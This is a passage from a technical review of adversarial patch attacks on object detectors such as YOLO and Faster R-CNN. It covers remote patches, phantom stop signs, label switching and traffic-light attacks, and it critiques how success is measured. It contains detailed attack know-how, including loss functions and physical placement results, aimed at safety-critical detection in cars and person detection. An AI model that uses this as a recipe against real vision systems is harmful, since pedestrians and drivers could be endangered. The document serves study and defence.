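| Outcome | DPatch's loss (lower is better for the attacker) | Lee and Kolter's loss (higher is better) |
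|---|---|---|
| Patch ignored, dog and bicycle detected | 3.81 | 0.02 |
| Patch detected, dog and bicycle detected | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Patch ignored, dog and bicycle missed | 3.00 | at least 2.00 |
| Patch detected, dog and bicycle missed | 0 | at least 2.50 |

Getting the patch detected removes 79% of DPatch's loss, even if the detector still finds the dog and the bicycle, while hiding both objects removes only 21%. Training therefore works mainly on the patch's own cell, and once the patch is detected, only 0.81 of the loss is left to reduce. With Lee and Kolter's loss, most of the gain comes from the cells that contain real objects.

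This is their explanation in numbers, which they only suspect is right because they didn't test it separately. It fits their results with the clipped DPatch, where the detector often reported the patch but still detected the other objects. It also fits the success of the unclipped version, because a patch with unlimited pixel values can satisfy the first part of the loss and still be strong enough to satisfy the second.

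### The webcam test

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam while YOLOv3 processed the video in real time. The patch suppressed detections of objects it didn't overlap, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on objects farther away. When they placed it at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it failed against objects that the detector recognized with enough confidence. They showed example frames and gave no success rate, so the test shows that a printed patch can work but not how often it does.

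Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured how the effect weakens with distance. In a fixed indoor scene, they digitally pasted a patch of this kind at many positions and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch stopped working at about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box, roughly a third of the width of a 720p video frame. The test covered one object in one scene, and the range also depended on patch size and resolution.

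### Do the boxes compete?

Liu and colleagues attribute the remote effect to competition, with the patch taking up the detector's boxes and leaving none for the real objects. This could happen in Faster R-CNN, where normally only the 300 highest-scoring proposals reach the second network. YOLO has no such limit. It compares each box with the threshold separately, and non-maximum suppression discards only boxes that heavily overlap a higher-scoring one, so a high-scoring box in the corner can't remove the box around a dog in the centre.

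The clipped DPatch is also evidence against this account, since it attracted confident detections while the detector still found the other objects. Lee and Kolter's stronger patch also attracted most of the boxes. But their loss rewards both false detections on the patch and missed objects, so the two could occur together without one causing the other.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, designed an attack that doesn't depend on competition. They trained a separate patch for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes to lower that class's probability wherever the class really appeared, and left objectness out of the loss. Each patch covered just under 6% of the picture, in the top left corner, and they used only pictures in which it didn't overlap an object of the attacked class. They also ignored false detections on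 the patch when they computed mAP, because these can lower the score without hiding anything. YOLOv2's mAP still fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. In a related test with patches made for single pictures, white and random squares in the same corner had no effect.

### How far a patch's influence reaches

A patch can affect a distant object only if the detector's output at the object depends on the patch's pixels. The part of the image that an output depends on is called its receptive field. In YOLOv2, the last layers work on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, and six of them use filters of 3 by 3 cells. Each of these six layers passes information one cell further in every direction, so the output for the centre cell depends on the whole grid.

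A patch's influence is uneven across the receptive field. *Optimal Remote Adversarial Patches are NOT Rectangles* (Oonishi and Nakai, 2022) models how it spreads. One patch pixel starts with an influence of 1 and all other pixels with 0, and each layer of 3-by-3 filters replaces every value with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. After one layer, nine pixels have an influence of 1/9 each. After two layers, the influence reaches 25 pixels, with 9/81 at the centre and 1/81 at each corner. With more layers, it forms nearly circular rings that fade outwards. Yu and colleagues had already seen this pattern in experiments, and it would explain why the printed patch was less effective on distant objects.

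Small objects should be harder for a distant patch to affect, because many detectors find them from earlier layers, where receptive fields are smaller. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) say a main difficulty in attacking face detectors is that a remote patch has a very restricted range when faces are small.

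The most direct test is to shrink the receptive field and attack again. Saha and colleagues built a YOLOv2 whose later layers use filters of a single cell, which pass nothing sideways. By the layer sizes, each output then depends on an area about 180 pixels wide in a picture of 416. They also tried two milder changes to the training. One penalized any influence on a detection from outside its box. The other used pictures with objects pasted in from unrelated photographs, so that surroundings became a poor clue to what an object was. The mAP values are in percent:

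| Version of YOLOv2 | No patch | Patch in the corner | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Trained with pasted-in objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Single-cell filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |

With single-cell filters, the remote effect disappeared, which is strong evidence that the patch acts through wide receptive fields. But removing them makes the detector so much worse that it does only slightly better on clean pictures than the standard detector does under attack. The penalty on outside influence lowered the score on clean pictures by less than one point but stopped only about half of the effect.

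### Is it context?

A wide receptive field makes it possible for a patch to affect the detection of a distant object. Saha and colleagues attribute the detector's reliance on distant pixels to context. Boats usually appear on water and trains on rails, so a detector trained on such photographs can use the surroundings to help identify an object, and a patch can mislead it by changing those surroundings.

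The version trained with pasted-in objects supports them. Its filters are as wide as in the standard YOLOv2, yet it lost only a quarter as many points. But its training also included thousands of pictures with foreign material, which it may simply have learned to ignore, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The results for single classes only partly fit the context account. "Aeroplane" fell from 79.3% to 29.7% and "train" from 87.6% to 42.1%, and both usually appear in typical surroundings. "Dining table" should depend on context at least as much, since chairs and plates often hide most of the table, but it fell only from 77.4% to 77.1%. With 68 test pictures for aeroplanes and 106 for tables, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Perhaps a patch can imitate the absence of sky more easily than the absence of chairs, but nobody has tested that. The spreading model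 doesn't explain the difference either, because it treats all classes alike.

Wide receptive fields are necessary for a patch to hide objects it does not touch, at least in YOLOv2, and learned context probably strengthens the effect. Competition between boxes may matter in Faster R-CNN but explains little in YOLO.

### Arcs, crescents and whole backgrounds

If a pixel's influence fades equally in all directions, a rectangle is a poor shape for a remote patch, because its corners lie farther from the target than they need to. Oonishi and Nakai used their model to find a better shape. They restricted the patch to two strips along the left and right edges of the picture, took the centre as the target, and chose the 9,800 pixels with the most influence on it. These pixels formed two pieces of a circle around the centre. In a separate experiment without the model, they selected the pixels through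 training, and the patch again formed parts of a circle.

YOLOv2's average "detection rate" was 9.27% with the curved patches and 12.81% with two rectangles of the same total area. This rate is the average confidence of the best box for the attacked class, not the share of objects detected. For "person", it was 12.7% with the curved patches and 26.2% with the rectangles, but for six of the 20 classes the curved patches gave the higher rate. Oonishi and Nakai gave no value for unpatched pictures, so the comparison shows only that the curved shape worked better on average than the rectangles.

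The best shape also depends on the network and on where the objects are. Oonishi and Nakai (2025), in *Universal Shape of Strong Remote Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that strong remote patches were crescent-shaped in a test imitating autonomous driving.

Instead of adding a small patch, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, replaced the whole background of each picture with one trained pattern, using a mask to leave the objects untouched. They demonstrated the attack against YOLOv5 with an LED screen as the physical background. This kind of attack particularly needs a control, because any strange background also removes the real context. Their example includes random noise for comparison.

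Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, in *Adversarial Background*, applied a texture to the full scene and lowered YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 percentage points. In a physical test on a 70-inch monitor, the texture prevented detection in 70% of video frames. It also lowered recall by 35 points against ObjectSeeker, a defence that runs the detector on copies of the picture with different parts painted over, in the hope that one copy loses the patch and keeps some of the object. Oonishi and Nakai (2024) had already found that using several remote patches together greatly weakens this defence, which was designed mainly for a single patch. A texture that fills the scene is the extreme case, because painting over one part leaves most of it in place.

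### On the roof or around the car

Whether a patch works better on an object or around it can depend on whether the patch is digital or printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with three strips on the ground around the car, using a YOLOv3 detector trained on aerial images. In digital tests, the strips lowered the cars' objectness by 85.5% on average, and the roof patch lowered it by 72.6%.

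Their mAP values don't support such a clear ranking:

| Placement | No patch | Random pattern | Trained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Around the car | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |

By this measure, the roof patch is slightly stronger. Random strips that don't cover the car also halve mAP, so more than half of the total drop comes from putting any unusual object next to the car. The trained pattern accounts for the other 20 points.

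For printed patches, Woo and Lee rely on measurements from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which the roof patch clearly outperformed the strips. In two tests with parked cars in sunlight, the roof patch reduced average objectness to 25% and 29% of its normal value. The strips reduced it only to 43% and 75%, although three of them use nearly twice as much printed paper. Woo and Lee suggest that an attack through the surroundings must be positioned exactly relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes in viewpoint spoil it. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

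None of these remote attacks targeted a detector newer than YOLOv5 (2020), and the 2026 aerial study still used YOLOv3 (2018). Patches have hidden people from YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 in digital tests, but those patches were on the people themselves. Newer convolutional detectors also have wide receptive fields, so they are probably vulnerable to remote patches too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

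## How does a patch make a detector see things that are not there?

The clipped DPatch failed to hide objects, but YOLOv3 often detected the patch itself as an object. An attacker who wants a false detection usually also wants to choose its class, for example to make the detector label a patterned sticker as a stop sign.

A printed photograph of a stop sign can also make a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. YOLO detected many of the unaltered stop signs that Lu and colleagues printed on A4 paper. A phantom patch is therefore interesting mainly when people don't see the object in it, and the natural control is an ordinary picture of the object at the same size. The main studies of phantom patches don't report that comparison.

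### Raising one box over the threshold

On a blank wall, all of a detector's boxes start with scores near zero. To push one over the threshold, Eykholt and colleagues trained a sticker to raise first the box's objectness to 0.2 and then its "stop sign" probability. They pasted the sticker at random places in the training pictures.

Suppose a box on the wall starts with an objectness of 0.01 and a "stop sign" probability of 0.02, so its score is their product, 0.0002. The first step raises the objectness to 0.2, which brings the score to only 0.004. The second step then has to raise the "stop sign" probability to 0.5 for the score to reach the cut-off of 0.1.

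The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this order. It reads

J = o + (1 − o) · P("stop sign"),

where o is 1 if the objectness is above 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, it raises the class probability while the objectness is still low, and has nothing left to improve once the objectness passes 0.2. The order in the paper's text is the one that fits the threshold.

The low cut-off makes the attacker's task easier. At YOLOv2's default threshold of 0.25, a box with an objectness of 0.2 could never produce a detection, even with a "stop sign" probability of 100%. Training can push the objectness above 0.2 as a side effect, but the objective does not reward this.

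Eykholt and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a cupboard and an office wall, filming from within 10 feet (3 metres), and YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames. They used several copies of the sticker, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. One of their frames shows four stickers. If a frame counted as a success whenever the detector reported a stop sign at one or more of four stickers, and the stickers failed independently, each sticker alone would have worked in only 7% to 32% of frames.

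### A poster that works near and far

A phantom stop sign that appears only within 3 metres is of little use against a moving car. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao and colleagues tried to extend the range with a "nested patch", which has one pattern for long distances and another in its centre for short ones.

The design relies on how YOLOv3 handles objects of different sizes. It predicts boxes on three grids, the finest of which has 52 by 52 cells and is for small objects. The detector reports an object if any grid finds it, so an attacker can target the easiest one. Zhao and colleagues chose the finest, reasoning that it is easier to fool because it has few pixels to go on. From far away, the whole poster is small enough for this grid. From close up, the poster is too large, but its centre is about the right size.

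The training loop accordingly checks how large the poster is in each picture. If it is below a set size, the program updates the whole pattern, and if it is above that size, only the centre. At every step it lowers

(1 − objectness) + β Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

for the grid cell on which the poster's centre falls. Here pⱼ is the probability of class j, yⱼ is the value the attacker wants for it, and β is a weight. Unlike the sticker's two steps, this loss raises the objectness and the target class together.

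The researchers printed a stop-sign phantom as a 60-by-60-centimetre poster and filmed it with two phones. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in:

- over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle up to 60 degrees;
- over 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, at angles up to 45 degrees;
- over 80% of frames at all distances up to 25 metres, if the camera faced the poster directly.

On a sunny day, the poster still worked well between 5 and 15 metres, but its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres. Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop to glare.

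They also filmed the poster from a car that started 25 metres away. On a straight road, the phantom appeared in 63% of frames at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 81% and 78%, so speed made no consistent difference.

These results are far better than the sticker's, but they don't show how much the nesting contributed, because the detector, the loss and the printed object also changed. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing a poster without the nested centre.

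The poster also fooled some detectors that were not used to train it. Faster R-CNN detected the phantom stop sign in 51.8% of indoor frames and 48.2% of outdoor frames. Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector, did so in 56.2% of outdoor frames but only 2% of indoor ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is especially sensitive to stop signs, which would make them easy to fake and hard to hide. This is consistent with the outdoor rate but doesn't explain why the indoor rate was so low.

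The paper's best-known result, a 92.4% success rate, is for its hiding attack, which Zhao and colleagues tested indoors on a real stop sign. Training with realistic backgrounds raised that attack's average success rate against YOLOv3 at 5 to 25 metres from 31% to 53%, and adding the loss on hidden-layer features raised it to 60%. Hiding worked better from far away and the phantom worked better close up, plausibly because a closer camera gets a clearer view of both the real sign and the printed pattern.

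### When a brief phantom is enough

A success rate per frame doesn't show what a car would do, because some cars remember signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, examined four car models sold in the United States and found that three of them do this. The researchers held up a real sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed it.

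This memory favours phantoms. To hide a sign, a patch has to work every time the car could detect it, whereas a phantom has to work only once. Suppose a car gets five independent chances to detect a sign on its approach, and a patch succeeds at each with a probability of 50%. Then

- a hiding attack succeeds overall with a probability of 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%;
- a phantom attack succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

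The two attacks would look equally effective if we only counted frames. The shortest display Wang and colleagues tried lasted one second, so a false detection in a single frame may not enter the memory. They tested adversarial patterns on the road only for hiding attacks, and they don't report how often phantoms fooled these cars.

### A thousand photographs of printed patches

The tests so far covered one class, the stop sign, and the researchers knew how to film their own patches. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) collected a broader sample. It adapted the ShapeShifter method to make 60 patches, one circle and one square for each pairing of three detectors with ten classes, including "apple", "cat", "person" and "suitcase". Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches, which were about 25 cm across, in public places of their choice, with varied distances,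 angles and lighting.

A patch counted as successful if the detector reported, with more than 30% confidence, an object that overlapped it. An IoU of 0.1 was enough, but the reported box could be at most twice as large as the patch, to exclude objects such as a bench under the patch. The table shows how each detector responded to the patches made for it, first when Braunegg and colleagues pasted them into COCO pictures and then in the photographs.

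| Detector | Pasted: chosen class | Pasted: any class | Photographed: chosen class | Photographed: any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 89% | 17% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 70% | 6% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 78% | 3% | 29% |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that patches lose much of their effect in the real world. On Faster R-CNN, though, most of the drop in detections of the chosen class seems to come from the photographed patches being smaller. They typically filled about 2% of the picture, while most of the pasted ones were much larger. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the picture, the photographed ones produced their chosen class 15% of the time and the pasted ones 7%. Among medium-sized patches, the rates were 100% and 64%, though the 100% comes from only nine photographs. On RetinaNet, the photographed patches did worse than the pasted ones even within the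 same size group.

The "any class" columns are harder to interpret because the labels often matched the card's shape. In the photographs, circular patches were labelled as kites, umbrellas, frisbees and doughnuts, and square ones as televisions, books, handbags and kites. A detector might well label a brightly coloured square card as a book or a kite whatever its pattern. Without photographs of plain or randomly coloured cards, nobody can tell how many of these detections the adversarial pattern caused. The chosen-class figures are better evidence, because a detector is unlikely to label a blank card as a cat.

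Some of the patches contain regions that resemble their target, such as apple-like shapes in an "apple" patch. This may help explain why, in the photographs, the patches made for SSD produced their chosen class more often on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD itself (6%). A pattern that partly looks like the object could work better on a detector that is better at finding small objects, even if the patch was made for a different detector.

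### Changing the label but keeping the box

A mislabeling attack needs a real object that the detector still finds but labels incorrectly. The "teddy bear" patch against YOLOv2 did something like this by accident. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch designed to make a traffic camera's detector label any car as a bus when placed on the car's hood.

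This goal leaves a patch less freedom than hiding does. Two conditions have to hold at once:

- no box around the car that still has "car" as its top class may score above the threshold;
- at least one box in the same place must score above the threshold as "bus".

To switch a label from "car" to "bus", a patch must suppress "car", as in a hiding attack, and produce "bus", as in a phantom attack. A patch that only has to suppress "car" can lower the scores of the boxes or push them towards any other class. A label switch fails if the patch only lowers the scores or pushes the boxes towards a class other than "bus".

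Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes only within a class, so a patch can also make a detector report one object twice. Suppose three boxes around a car pass the threshold, and the patch changes the labels of two of them to "bus". The detector discards the weaker "bus" box but keeps the "car" box, so it reports a car and a bus in the same place. Shapira and colleagues call this double detection.

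It also complicates the training. A program that looks for boxes labelled "car" in the patched picture loses track of a box as soon as the patch has changed its label to "truck", or has lowered its score too far. Shapira and colleagues instead ran the detector on the clean picture, noted where the cars were, and used every box that overlapped one of them in the patched picture, whatever its label. They then minimized

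0.2 · L_car + 0.8 · L_bus + 3 · L_tv

L_car is small when the "car" scores are low, L_bus is small when the "bus" scores are high, and L_tv is the usual smoothness penalty. L_bus has a larger weight so that the "bus" score rises before the "car" score falls. Otherwise, the box would drop below the threshold, and the attack would hide the car instead of relabelling it.

Shapira and colleagues tested their patch on YOLOv5s, the smaller version of YOLOv5 they used. It switched the label of 94.6% of 1,084 cars in new frames from the training video, while a patch of random colours switched 4.2%. Patches trained on one video and tested on another camera's footage switched 88% to 93.5%. When the researchers trained a patch using only the boxes labelled "car", it switched only 55.3%, and double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%. These results are good evidence that the stray boxes are the main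 obstacle.

The 94.6% figure somewhat overstates the patch's effect. It and the 12.2% of double detections add up to more than 100%, so some cars must be in both counts, and the detector probably reported only a bus for between 82% and 88% of the cars. Cars are also fairly similar to buses, and in one of the other videos the random patch alone switched 13.3% of the labels.

The printed patch had a success rate of 95.9% on two remote-controlled toy cars, compared with 3.7% for a printed random patch. On the side door, where it had not been placed during training, the success rate was still 94.2%, but a third of the results were double detections. The patch was made for YOLOv5s and switched only about 10% of labels on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, where the double-detection rates were 31% and 43%. A single patch trained on all three detectors had a success rate of between 78% and 88% on each.

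### One patch with several effects

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines hiding and mislabeling in a single printed pattern whose effect depends on a trigger, either coloured light on the patch or an object placed near it, such as a traffic cone. Without the trigger, the detector is supposed to see an ordinary stop sign. The training objective sums one loss for each condition: a normal detection without coloured light, a missed sign under one colour, and a wrong label under another. Each condition rules out some patterns that would satisfy the others, so every added effect makes a suitable pattern harder to find.

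Jiang and colleagues used the same patch on the same sign both to hide the sign and to have it mislabeled, so the two goals can be compared fairly directly. In the physical test, they lit a 50-by-50-centimetre print with a cheap flashlight and coloured filters, and the wrong label was "traffic light". The table gives the success rates for each goal.

| Detector | Digital: hidden | Digital: mislabelled | Printed: hidden | Printed: mislabelled |
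|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 95.6% | 91.8% | 98.9% | 60.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 91.2% | 75.4% | 96.7% | 58.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.6% | 85.1% | 96.1% | 69.2% |

Mislabeling a sign was harder than hiding it on every detector, and printing the patch affected mislabeling far more. This agrees with the argument from the two conditions, but the hiding rates may overstate the patch's effect, because strong coloured light can itself make a sign harder to recognize. That helps an attacker who wants the detector to miss the sign, but not one who needs a particular wrong label. The patch met all its goals together, including normal behaviour without the light, in only 37% to 49% of the physical trials. Jiang and colleagues also say that the patch works less well in daylight, when the coloured light is hard to see.

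One experiment tested whether a patch could stay harmless until a traffic cone appeared and then hide a sign from the detector. In the physical test, YOLOv5 missed the sign in 95.5% of frames when the cone was within 5 cm of the sign and in 51.5% when it was 15 to 20 cm away. Beyond 30 cm, the cone had almost no effect. Digital tests with COCO pictures again showed that adding a second attack lowers the success rate. On YOLOv5, a patch that switched from harmless to hiding succeeded in 87.9% of trials, while one that was always active and switched between two attacks succeeded in 52.1%.

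### Few results on newer detectors

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure phantom or mislabeling attacks on current detectors. The phantom rates above come from YOLOv2, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, SSD, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, all from 2018 or earlier. The sticker would need only the second of its two training steps against newer YOLO versions without an objectness score, but we can't infer from this how often a printed phantom would succeed.

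There is slightly more evidence for mislabeling. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's output scores and adjusts the patch's position, pattern and size within a limited number of trial inputs. In one example, a printed patch changes YOLO's top prediction from "bicycle" (95% confidence) to "motorbike" (36%). In another, a digital patch 60 pixels wide changes it from "boat" (91%) to "cat" (92%). The first example counts as mislabeling only if the detector's confidence threshold is low enough. At the 40% threshold that Thys and colleagues used, the detector would report neither vehicle, and the patch would count as a hiding attack.

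In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) attacked YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 with universal patches placed directly under a red traffic light to make it be detected as green. Such an attack can easily add a false light or hide the real one instead of changing its label. A pattern trained towards "green light" tends to contain green blobs, which the detector may report as a separate light, so they added a penalty on green pixels. With a mobile traffic light, they also added a loss to keep the bounding box in place. That version worked digitally, but once printed it only suppressed the red light without producing a green one.

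They then drove a research car past patched traffic lights on a test site, with a YOLOv8 model as part of its full perception system. That system compares detections with a map of known traffic lights, so it filtered out phantom lights, and it treated a missing light as "unknown". Where two lights applied to the car's lane, patching one had no effect. At junctions with a single light, the patch only slightly lowered the system's confidence under a clear sky. Under cloud, it sometimes changed the detected colour from red to green. Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rates.

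The switch sometimes worked at medium distances, and the car then kept its speed towards a red light. Closer than 7 metres, the system sometimes recovered the right colour, and the car alternated between driving on and braking hard. Within 2 metres it always recognized the red light, but by then it was too late, and the car stopped in the intersection.

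## How is a patch's success measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

A patch's success rate against a detector depends on the detector's confidence threshold. If a patch lowers a detector's confidence score for a person from 0.9 to 0.45, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.3.

Papers on hiding people use different cut-offs. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, Pavlitskaya and colleagues used 0.5, and *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) used 0.6. A high cut-off makes hiding attacks look stronger and phantom attacks weaker, because it removes both real and false boxes. Wu and colleagues had a better reason for their choice, since for most detectors they used the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall on ordinary pictures.

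Another solution is to average the success rate over many cut-offs. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) uses nine, from 0.1 to 0.9, and counts a person as detected only if the score is above the cut-off. The person at 0.45 is then hidden at five of the nine, which gives a success rate of 0.56. But the same person without a patch, at 0.9, also counts as hidden at one of the nine, which gives 0.11, so even an averaged rate needs a baseline for comparison.

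### Subtracting the effect of covering

Wu and colleagues used several control patches to measure how much of a patch's effect comes from covering part of the person. For one version of Faster R-CNN, the AP for people was:

| Patch | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7 |
| Random noise | 53.0 |
| Part of a painting by Seurat | 47.9 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 |

The trained patch lowers AP by 57.6 points, but the grey patch alone lowers it by 32.8, so the pattern accounts for 24.8 points, less than half of the total. With random noise as the control, the pattern would appear to account for 31.9 points, so the safest comparison is with whichever control lowers AP the most.

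Wu and colleagues also photographed people holding the printed YOLOv2 patch upside down, as a control with the same colours, shapes and area. The flipped patch did poorly, which is good evidence that the attack depends on the particular pattern and not just on holding a busy poster.

Comparing an adversarial pattern only with ordinary clothing can overstate how much optimizing the pattern helps. In digital tests at a cut-off of 0.7, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.4% for an optimized pattern, 38.2% for a random pattern and 4.7% for ordinary clothing. Optimization therefore accounts for about 48 of the 82 points between the optimized pattern and ordinary clothing.

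Subtracting the control's success rate can also understate an attack. Suppose a grey patch hides 30 of 100 people, and a trained patch hides the same 30 and 50 more. The raw success rate is 80%, and subtracting the control gives 50%. But the grey patch left only 70 people for the pattern to hide, and it hid 50 of them, or 71%. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, call this 71% the conditional attack success rate and use it as their measure. Its drawback is that each model is scored on its own set of pictures, those in which it still detects the person under the grey patch. On street scenes, one of their models did so in only 366 of 999 pictures, so its rate describes just those 366.

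For remote patches, Pavlitskaya and colleagues built their white-square control into the success rate:

success rate = average of max(0, 1 − N_patch / N_white)

Here N_patch and N_white are the numbers of objects the detector finds with the patch and with the white square. If it finds two with the patch and five with the square, the picture scores 60%. The formula uses only the number of boxes, not which objects they belong to, so a false detection can cancel out a hidden object. It also treats any increase as zero. If the patch lowers the count from 4 to 3 in one picture and raises it from 4 to 5 in another, the total is unchanged, but the average success rate is 12.5%.

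Some tests have no unpatched baseline. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), which describes attempts to hide a green vase from YOLOv2, warns against ranking patches by the number of frames in which the detector finds the vase, because that count doesn't show how often the detector would have found it without a patch.

### When the detector marks its own work

Thys and colleagues scored their patches against YOLOv2's detections on the clean images. This avoids manual labelling and isolates the patch's effect, but it leaves out anyone the detector missed in the clean images.

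Suppose a picture shows ten people, and the detector finds six of them and mistakes a coat rack for a seventh. With a patch on each person, it finds only three of those six. Its recall falls from 100% to 43% when measured against its own earlier output, but from 60% to 30% when measured against the real people. Both measurements are accurate, but results from the two methods can't be compared directly.

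Starting values can also differ because of the overlap rule. Bayer and colleagues reported an AP of 59% for unpatched YOLOv10, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A loose box around the right person fails the stricter thresholds. The AP would be higher at 0.5 alone, so the 59% isn't evidence that YOLOv10 is worse than a detector with a clean AP of 100% in another paper.

### Per person, per picture or per video

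If a patch hides one of the four people in a picture, its success rate is 25% per person. Per picture, it is 100% if hiding one person is enough and 0% if all four have to disappear. A patch that hides each person independently with 20% probability hides at least one person in 59% of four-person pictures.

For videos, *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on printed camouflage, measures success by the share of frames in which the detector misses the person. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) also uses a much stricter measure, which counts a video as a success only if the detector misses the person in every frame. If a garment worked in 99% of frames and the frames were independent, it would hide its wearer throughout a 100-frame video only 37% of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figure would probably be higher. The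 stricter measure is the relevant one for an alarm that goes off at a single detection.

The result also depends on the camera positions in the test. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared printed patches in seven real scenes with two kinds of simulation. Pasting a transformed patch into flat pictures gave success rates that agreed with the real ones to 93.5% overall, and a 3D reconstruction of the scene reached 99.3%. Despite this overall agreement, the flat method could predict a high success rate where the printed patch almost never worked, when the camera was close and at a steep angle.

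### Boxes that are still there

Suppose a patch splits the box around a person into two, one around the head and one around the legs, each with an IoU of 0.3 with the full body. Both boxes fall below the usual minimum of 0.5, so they count in AP as two false alarms and a missed person, although the detector has reported the person twice.

Wu and colleagues saw detectors draw boxes around only part of a person wearing adversarial clothing, and the clothing looked more effective when measured by average precision (AP). They therefore also sorted the results into three groups: success if there was no box, partial success if a box covered less than half of the person, and failure if the detector found the person. By this count, sweatshirts with patterns designed to fool YOLOv2 fully succeeded against it about half the time.

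Reporting missed objects and false alarms separately also helps. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) does this for an attack on object detection in radar images. The attack reduced mAP by 26.8% more than the next best attack, but its miss rate, 41.3%, was only 10.9 points higher. It also caused about one false alarm per image, about 0.3 more than the next best attack, which probably explains part of its lead in mAP.

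Liang and colleagues sorted detector failures by whether the model returned no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. On street scenes, their patches succeeded against YOLO11s in 86.1% of pictures and against Grounding DINO-Tiny, a detector that accepts written class names, in 62.1%. YOLO11s returned no box in 81.5% of pictures. Grounding DINO-Tiny did so in only 8.8%, and in most of the attack's successes against it, it returned a box in the wrong place.

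For language models that take images and write box coordinates as text, the minimum overlap (IoU) required between the predicted box and the correct one can decide the result. Qwen3-VL-2B, one such model, returned a box for every picture, but it failed in 20.1% of them at a minimum IoU of 0.5 and in 95.6% at 0.9.

### A stricter measure for driving

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that mAP and the ordinary success rate both overstate the danger to pedestrians. A car would still brake for a box around someone's upper body, even if the box is too small to count as correct. Their own measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), has two rules:

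- a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the person's true box at all;
- a picture counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

PASR is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, counting only those in which the detector found someone before the attack. A lower mAP or a higher PASR indicates a stronger attack. The table compares pairs of patches that the two metrics rank in opposite order. T-SEA is an earlier attack, and P3A is the attack that Cao and colleagues designed with PASR in mind.

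| Tested on | Patch | mAP | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Thys and colleagues, trained on YOLOv2 | 74.7% | 31.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | T-SEA, trained on YOLOv2 | 53.4% | 26.0% |
| YOLOv8 | P3A, trained on YOLOv2 | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| YOLOv8 | P3A, trained on SSD | 62.3% | 43.2% |
| RT-DETRv2 | T-SEA, trained on YOLOv4-tiny | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| RT-DETRv2 | P3A, trained on YOLOv4-tiny | 59.9% | 44.3% |
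| YOLO11 | T-SEA, trained on YOLOv4 | 54.0% | 39.7% |
| YOLO11 | P3A, trained on YOLOv4 | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The most striking results are for Faster R-CNN, where a random patch gave an mAP of 82.5% and a PASR of 23.1%. T-SEA lowered the mAP by 29 points more than the random patch did, yet it completely hid someone in only 3% more of the pictures. Most of its apparent strength on this detector must come from misplaced or extra boxes.

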